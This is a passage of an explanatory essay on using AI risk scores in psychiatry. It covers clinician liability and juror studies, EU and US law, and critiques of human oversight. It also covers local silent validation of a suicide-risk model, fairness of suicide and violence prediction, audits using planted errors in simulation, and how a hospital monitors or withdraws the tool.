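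Madeira and colleagues argue that liability affects psychiatrists long before anyone sues. If an institution presents a tool as validated, psychiatrists may feel exposed when they depart from it without a written reason, and just as exposed when they follow it and a patient is harmed. Madeira and colleagues cite an Italian survey of 254 psychiatrists in which most reported practising defensively. Defensive practice was more common among younger and less experienced psychiatrists, and previous complaints were not the main difference between those who practised defensively and those who did not. The survey did not concern AI, but software might strengthen this tendency.

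Fear of a lawsuit pushes psychiatrists towards detaining a patient more than towards discharging one. A needless detention harms the patient, but a suicide after discharge is more likely to lead to a large claim, and many American states protect clinicians who detain someone in good faith. A high score from the software therefore adds to the pressure to detain, while a low score counters it.

### How jurors might judge the clinician

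Most American malpractice cases settle before trial, but lawyers consider how a jury might decide when they negotiate. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice gave the physician no similar protection.

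The second finding differs from the legal analysis above, in which a physician who follows standard care is safe from liability. Jurors may treat the AI's opinion as evidence in its own right. If so, a physician is safer agreeing with the AI than disagreeing with it, whatever standard care requires.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) measured how disagreeing with AI affects a radiologist's perceived liability. The study described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and was being sued, and participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

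| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found the bleed, but many of its warnings are false alarms | 49% |

When a radiologist overrode a correct AI, the share of people siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. The share fell by only six points when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. A radiologist who knew these figures might start calling patients back just because the software had flagged them.

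The last row suggests a remedy, because information about false alarms removed the whole penalty for disagreeing. If Denise's screen showed that four in five flagged emergency patients make no recorded attempt within 90 days, that figure could help the psychiatrist interpret the score and later help a jury understand why he overrode it.

These participants read short descriptions online and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. A missed bleed is also visible on the scan afterwards, but nobody can check whether Denise's suicide was foreseeable. Jurors might therefore be more forgiving of a psychiatrist, or they might rely on the score even more.

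### What the hospital and developer may owe

Denise's family would probably sue the hospital as well. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and a hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by installing a score without testing it on local patients or training anyone to use it. Madeira and colleagues think several parties will often share the fault. They would divide responsibility according to who controlled each risk and could have prevented it.

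Suppose the developer's model overstated risk, the hospital never checked it, and a psychiatrist needlessly detained a patient without listening to the patient's sister. A court might set damages at $1 million and assign 30% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the hospital and 20% to the psychiatrist. In some places, each would owe only its own share. In others, the patient could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that party would then have to recover the other shares. There, if the developer had gone bankrupt, the hospital and psychiatrist could end up paying its $300,000. A contract that makes the hospital cover the developer's losses could also leave the hospital paying the developer's share.

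No study has established how real juries would set these percentages for AI in psychiatry. Surveys suggest that the clinician would get most of the blame. In *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care*, Khullar, Casalino and colleagues (2021) asked who should be liable for an error in care involving AI, and respondents could name more than one party.

| Should be liable | Public | Physicians |
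|---|---|---|
| Physician | 66% | 57% |
| Software vendor | 33% | 44% |
| Health-care organisation | 23% | 29% |

American law can also protect developers from liability. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. If courts apply that rule to decision support, a developer could defend itself by arguing that the psychiatrist was supposed to exercise judgement.

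The EU is making it easier to bring claims against developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Madeira and colleagues explain that the damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

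However, the directive won't help a patient whose hospital misused a sound product. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but it listed the proposal for withdrawal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law. A 2025 Italian law treats AI in health care as an aid and keeps humans responsible for clinical decisions. That protects patients from automated decisions, but it may leave psychiatrists responsible for faults in the AI that they couldn't detect.

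### The moral crumple zone

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. One of her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed, and they received much of the blame. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

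A psychiatrist who relies on a wrong summary is like the Three Mile Island operators, because the display itself is misleading. A psychiatrist who has used a risk score for years and must assess a patient when the computer fails is more like the pilots.

The comparison is limited because Denise's psychiatrist has hours, while the pilots had minutes, and he can talk to her and her sister. If he ignores what they tell him and copies down the score, he deserves some of the blame. Clinicians who faced no liability would also have less reason to check a tool's score. Madeira and colleagues make this objection to a "reliance model", in which following a certified tool would partly protect the clinician from a claim. They also reject the opposite model, in which the clinician answers for everything because AI is just a tool.

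No-fault compensation, paid from insurance or a public fund, would spare families from proving whose mistake caused a death. Madeira and colleagues warn that it could also weaken the incentive to prevent mistakes, unless regulators acted against careless developers and hospitals or the fund could recover its money from them. No-fault compensation seems better for patients than a long dispute over how to divide liability, provided that someone does pursue the careless parties.

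### When oversight excuses a bad tool

In the 2021 paper on government algorithms mentioned earlier, Ben Green criticizes the rules themselves. He examined 41 policies that relied on human oversight. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could override the software, and others asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected of them. He concluded that the policies gave governments a reason to adopt flawed tools, because a human was supposedly there to catch the errors. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who shares this worry and says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

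Current law gives his argument some support. The European Commission's draft examples exempt software that summarises medical reports for officials deciding on health-care benefits, partly because the official must review the relevant information. The FDA's fourth condition exempts decision support partly because a clinician can review its basis. In both cases, the prospect of human review reduces regulation of the software. But a summary can omit a crucial remark, and the reviewer may have no reason to look for it.

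One reply is that the Act has safeguards besides oversight. Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements, which cover data quality, risk management and technical documentation. Article 26 also gives the hospital duties, which is close to the institutional responsibility Green favours. This is a good answer for high-risk systems, but it doesn't cover the tools the law exempts, and it will remain theoretical until the duties take effect.

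Another reply is that removing the requirement for a human could leave patients worse off. Denise would lose the chance to explain her side to someone who can change the decision, even if that person predicts suicide no better than the software does.

Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could examine the justification and the evidence before the agency adopted the tool. For Denise's hospital, this would mean first testing whether its own psychiatrists notice when the model is wrong, and only then letting them use its score to decide about a patient.

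## How a health service checks that oversight works

Only Denise's hospital can find out whether the model works on its patients and whether its psychiatrists notice when the model is wrong. This is true even if the developer has shown that the model worked somewhere else and the law requires hospitals to let psychiatrists override it.

### Permitted use

The hospital should start by writing down what staff may use the tool for. Johns Hopkins, for example, is developing an intake assistant called PhippsBot for the narrow purpose of helping a doctor gather information. "It's not making decisions," says the psychiatrist Jacob Taylor in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026).

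The rule for using a risk score needs tighter wording, because staff can use the same number to choose whom to phone, to skip the usual questions for patients with low scores, or to justify a detention. At Denise's hospital, the rule might say that a high score may prompt an assessment or an offer of follow-up, but nobody may cite a score as a reason to detain, discharge or skip an assessment.

The same document should name the clinician who makes the final decision and a senior person who can withdraw the tool. NHS Providers' *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026), a guide for English services, describes a London trust where senior clinical and operational staff meet regularly to oversee AI. Someone on duty also needs the power to switch off a faulty tool, because a committee can't do so between meetings. The guide's success stories should be read with some caution. One features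 two products from Limbic, and Digital Health's *NHS Confederation and Limbic explore AI use in mental health* (2025) reports that the company was working with the NHS Confederation on AI in mental health.

### Vanderbilt's silent test

Vanderbilt tested its suicide risk model on patients as they arrived for about ten months, without sending clinicians any alerts. The software calculated a score whenever an adult registered for an inpatient, emergency or day-surgery visit, making 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021, *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*). The researchers then counted the suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts recorded in the 30 days after discharge, and read the patients' records to confirm the coded attempts.

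| Setting | AUC for suicidal thoughts | AUC for suicide attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole medical centre | 0.836 | 0.797 |
| General adult hospital | 0.770 | 0.842 |
| Emergency department | 0.777 | 0.700 |
| Psychiatric care | 0.634 | 0.544 |

The model had an AUC of 0.9 for predicting suicide attempts on the data its developers used to build it, but in psychiatric care it ranked patients barely better than chance. Walsh and colleagues suggest that psychiatric patients share many of the risk factors the model relies on, and that psychiatric treatment may prevent some attempts. The AUC for the whole centre doesn't show this weakness, because a model can get a high overall AUC partly by ranking psychiatric patients above surgical ones. That doesn't help a psychiatrist judge which of two psychiatric patients is at higher risk.

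The published confidence interval for the 0.544 figure, 0.539 to 0.548, is misleadingly narrow. The researchers produced it by varying the minimum length of a patient's record, and the whole study recorded only 129 attempts, by 85 people.

The predicted risks were also too high. In settings where staff did not routinely ask every patient about suicide, the highest-scoring group had predicted risks of 2% to 24%, but only 29 of its 6,517 predictions (0.45%) preceded an attempt. Walsh and colleagues used outcomes from the first five months to rescale the scores, then checked the rescaled scores against outcomes from the next five. A standard test showed a clear mismatch between predicted and actual risk before the correction but not afterwards.

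The score added little at the top end in settings where staff already asked everyone about suicide. There were seven suicide attempts in 3,155 predictions for patients with scores of 4% to 36%, and seven in 3,153 for the middle group, with scores of 0.07% to 1.5%. The numbers are small, but a hospital would want to see them before interrupting clinicians with alerts.

Walsh and colleagues also see a use for very low scores. Few of the lowest-scoring patients made a recorded suicide attempt, and no longer screening them face to face would save staff about 50 hours a month if each screening takes a minute. But this is a different use from asking a question because of a high score, so the hospital would have to approve it separately.

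The researchers also compared groups by the number needed to screen, which is how many high-scoring patients clinicians would have to assess to reach one who goes on to make an attempt. It equals 1 divided by the positive predictive value.

| Patients in the highest-scoring group | Number needed to screen | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 256 | 0.39% |
| Women | 323 | 0.31% |
| White patients | 373 | 0.27% |
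| Black patients | 176 | 0.57% |
| Other patients | 407 | 0.25% |

High-scoring Black patients were about twice as likely as high-scoring White patients to attempt suicide. The model may underestimate Black patients' risk and so fail to flag some of them at a level of risk where it would flag a White patient. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since only 18 of the 85 people who made an attempt were Black. To find out, Vanderbilt would need the model's sensitivity for each group and data on many more attempts.

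### Errors that fall on some patients more than others

Larger studies have found that suicide models are less accurate for some groups. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* summarises a test on nearly 14 million mental-health visits in seven American health systems. The models ranked suicide risk least accurately for patients who were Black, American Indian or Alaskan Native, or had no recorded race. According to Psychiatric News Alert (2021), the researchers thought that some groups' records were less informative because those patients faced barriers to care and biased clinicians diagnosed them less often.

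The main worry with suicide models is that some groups miss out on help, while with models that predict violence on psychiatric wards it is that some groups face more coercion. Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues studied a pilot of a violence model in two Dutch clinics. In *Doubt or punish*, they note that staff respond to the risk of violence with measures such as isolation and sedation.

*Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* tested a model built on the records of 17,703 patients. The model performed fairly well overall, with an AUC of 0.812. But among patients who did not become aggressive, it more often flagged those who were Black or Middle Eastern, were men, lived in unstable or supported housing, or had been brought in by the police. Middle Eastern men had the highest rate of false alarms.

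A nurse reviewing those flags might not correct them, because staff make similar mistakes. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) examined staff ratings of violence risk during 12,650 stays at a Canadian psychiatric hospital. Patients who arrived with the police were 2.14 times as likely as those who came by themselves to get a high rating and then not become violent. Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients also had more false alarms than White patients, but the differences shrank or lost statistical significance after adjustment for factors such as police involvement, housing and diagnosis.

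Race still matters after that adjustment. If police bring in Black patients more readily, staff who treat a police escort as a sign of danger will still misjudge more Black patients. Some apparent false alarms may have helped prevent violence, because a nurse who expects it may calm the patient down. Even so, if the model and the nurse overestimate the risk of violence for the same patients, their agreement doesn't protect those patients from the error.

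A hospital can't make every kind of error equal. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* explains that there are several plausible definitions of fairness and that they can conflict mathematically. If *p* is the base rate in a group, then

false-positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value] × sensitivity

Suppose a model that predicts violence has a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 30% in two groups. In the first group, 5% of patients become violent, and in the second, 10% do. The model wrongly flags 7.4% of the non-violent patients in the first group and 15.6% in the second. Flagged patients are equally likely to become violent in either group, but a non-violent patient in the second is about twice as likely to be flagged. The recorded rates of violence may also be biased if staff record incidents more readily for some patients.

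The consequences of a flag should determine which errors a hospital compares most closely across groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of criminal-justice scores, shows how unequal false-alarm rates lead to unequal punishment when high scores bring stricter penalties. If a flag can lead to isolation, the hospital should look most closely at false alarms. *Improved Outcomes in Mental Healthcare Using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lustig, Hassan and colleagues, describes a planned model that would guide referrals to intensive outpatient clinics after discharge. Unequal sensitivity matters more for that model because patients it fails to flag would miss out on help.

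### Time and training

Checking a draft takes time that managers may already have counted as saved. NHS Providers describes a pilot at an English mental-health trust in which 76% of staff said scribe software saved them time. Between 61% and 80% of participants said its output was correct without editing, so a substantial minority did not. If a clinician sees 12 patients a day and needs four minutes to check each note, the rota has to include 48 minutes for checking. If the trust fills that time with extra appointments, clinicians lose the time for the checks it relies on as a safeguard.

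Course attendance is a poor measure of whether staff can catch errors, as the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial showed. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools* recommends teaching clinicians both what a tool can do and where it fails. The hospital should then test them on examples of those failures.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose Denise's hospital gives its clinicians 200 simulated cases, each with advice from the tool. The advice is correct in 180 cases, and the auditors have planted wrong advice in the other 20. Clinicians accept the correct advice in 172 cases and the wrong advice in 12, which is 60% of the cases where it was planted. A manager who saw only that clinicians agreed with the tool in 184 of 200 cases, or 92%, might be wrongly reassured.

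When checking whether review improved decisions, a health service can assume that a clinician who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision and one who rejects correct advice makes a wrong one.

| Reviewers | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the audit | 172 of 180 | 12 of 20 | 92% | 90% |
| Better reviewers with the same agreement | 180 of 180 | 4 of 20 | 92% | 98% |
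| Reviewers who accept everything | 180 of 180 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 90% |
| Reviewers who catch every error | 180 of 180 | 0 of 20 | 90% | 100% |

The clinicians corrected eight of the AI's errors but introduced eight new ones, so they made as many correct decisions as someone who accepted every AI suggestion. The reviewers who made every decision correctly had the lowest rate of agreement with the AI in the table.

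With only twenty planted errors, the true rate of accepting wrong advice could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, assuming the cases are independent, and the audit can't fairly rank individual clinicians. In some of the 12 wrong acceptances, the clinician might have been wrong even without the tool, so the auditors should also record what clinicians conclude before they see its advice.

### Where to plant the errors

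Errors planted in AI output to test whether clinicians notice them belong in simulation. In live care, a false "low risk" rating could send a patient home without a safety plan, and a false "high risk" rating could lead to her being detained overnight. She would not have agreed to either. Revealing the error after the psychiatrist signs the assessment would not be safe enough, because he might already have told a nurse to let her leave, and the false entry could stay in her record.

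The auditors can use actors or old records with identifying details removed, on a training system that cannot write to real patients' files. They should tell staff that some advice will be wrong, but not which cases or how many. Afterwards they should go through the errors with each clinician. If managers use the results for discipline, clinicians will learn to reject more advice during audits, and the auditors will find out little about what clinicians do on the ward.

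Clinicians may be more alert in a simulation, particularly if one output in ten is wrong and the real tool errs less often, so the hospital also needs to study real decisions. A second clinician can reassess a sample of past cases without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. The sample has to include cases where the clinician accepted the output, because an audit of overrides alone would miss the errors that clinicians failed to catch. If a reviewer finds a mistake that still matters, the hospital must contact the patient.

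### What professional bodies ask clinicians to review

Experts at the American Psychiatric Association stressed informed consent and "not ceding clinical decision-making to AI", according to *Artificial Intelligence at APA and on the Hill*. In the association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice*, its chief executive said it was still developing guidance for members. The American Psychological Association, a separate body also known as the APA, issued ethical guidance in 2025. Its main points include validating tools, telling clients about them and keeping human oversight, according to Videra Health's summary, *Navigating the APA’s AI Ethical Guidance* (2025).

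In Britain, the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *RCPsych and NHS England to develop guidance* (2026) announced joint guidance on AI scribes, due by September 2026. The planned guidance covers practitioners' accountability, consent and the limits of the technology. It excludes AI uses unrelated to this kind of note-taking, so it would not specify who should review a suicide-risk score.

Two other bodies put more weight on institutions. In its voluntary guidance of September 2025, written with the Coalition for Health AI, the Joint Commission asks hospitals to govern and monitor their AI tools, assess them for bias, train staff and report safety problems. The World Health Organization says in its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health that humans should stay in control of medical decisions, and that people harmed by an algorithm should be able to question the decision and seek redress.

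*How to Establish Oversight* is more specific about the individual clinician, who should review every AI recommendation and record how it influenced the decision. It also calls for audits of accuracy and fairness but does not specify how many cases to check or what error rate should lead a service to stop using a tool.

Much of this advice rests on expert opinion. Vanderbilt's silent test found real faults in a model, which is good evidence for local validation. However, it didn't measure whether finding them helped patients. Experiments with planted errors have measured over-reliance, but not whether regular audits reduce it. Naming a responsible clinician, protecting time for review and agreeing a stopping rule are sensible precautions that still need testing.

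### Telling patients and letting them object

The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026) recommends that doctors and health systems tell patients and families when they use AI in care. In England, a service using a scribe for a patient's own care must be open about it but does not need explicit consent, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). Asking for consent is still feasible, as between 89% and 96% of patients in the English pilot agreed to the scribe, depending on the team.

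The psychiatrist could tell Denise that software has estimated her risk from old records, that the estimate includes nothing from tonight's conversation, and that he will make the decision. A poster in the waiting room would do little to explain this to her at midnight. The psychiatrist can let her refuse the scribe because he can write the note himself. If the hospital won't let her refuse the score, he should tell her.

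A clinician who wants to detain a patient should tell her which facts he relied on. If he says that she took an overdose two months ago, she can reply that it was two years ago, and he can check. If she is right, the hospital has to correct the record, or the model will repeat the mistake next time.

Denise also needs a quick way to object, because a complaints office that replies in three weeks can't help someone facing a night in hospital. The second psychiatrist could hear her objections if they have the authority to release her. The hospital should count objections and how many succeed. If nobody objects, patients may be satisfied, or they may not know that they can object.

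### Monitoring and stopping the tool

Outcomes such as suicide attempts are too rare to give early warning of a fault in the model. If the hospital flags 500 patients every three months and their average predicted risk is 2%, it should expect 10 attempts among them, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 17. A model that had started to predict double each patient's true risk might therefore look normal for months.

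Staff can detect some failures sooner by monitoring the tool. Each day, they can check how many patients it flags, whether the spread of scores has changed and whether data such as medication lists are missing. Each month, they can check how quickly clinicians respond and whether response rates differ between groups. Over a longer period, they can compare predicted and actual suicide attempts.

Even that comparison gets harder once clinicians act on the scores, because when they prevent a suicide attempt, the patient's high score looks like a false alarm. Recalibrating on those results would lower the scores of the patients the extra care was protecting. Walsh and colleagues propose that future models include the care patients receive. The silent test is therefore especially valuable, because the hospital can't easily repeat it once staff depend on the alerts.

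The hospital should agree in advance what would make it stop using the tool. It should switch the tool off immediately if it gives every patient the same score or attaches results to the wrong patient. If accuracy declines gradually, the hospital might first review the tool and set a date by which it must fix or withdraw it. Staff need a procedure for working without the tool. British services can report suspected faults in medical devices through the regulator's Yellow Card scheme.

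After switching the tool off, the hospital still has to use its logs to find patients who have already had a wrong score, reassess those whose care may have depended on it and correct their records. Before clinicians see the scores again, it should run the repaired model silently on new patients.
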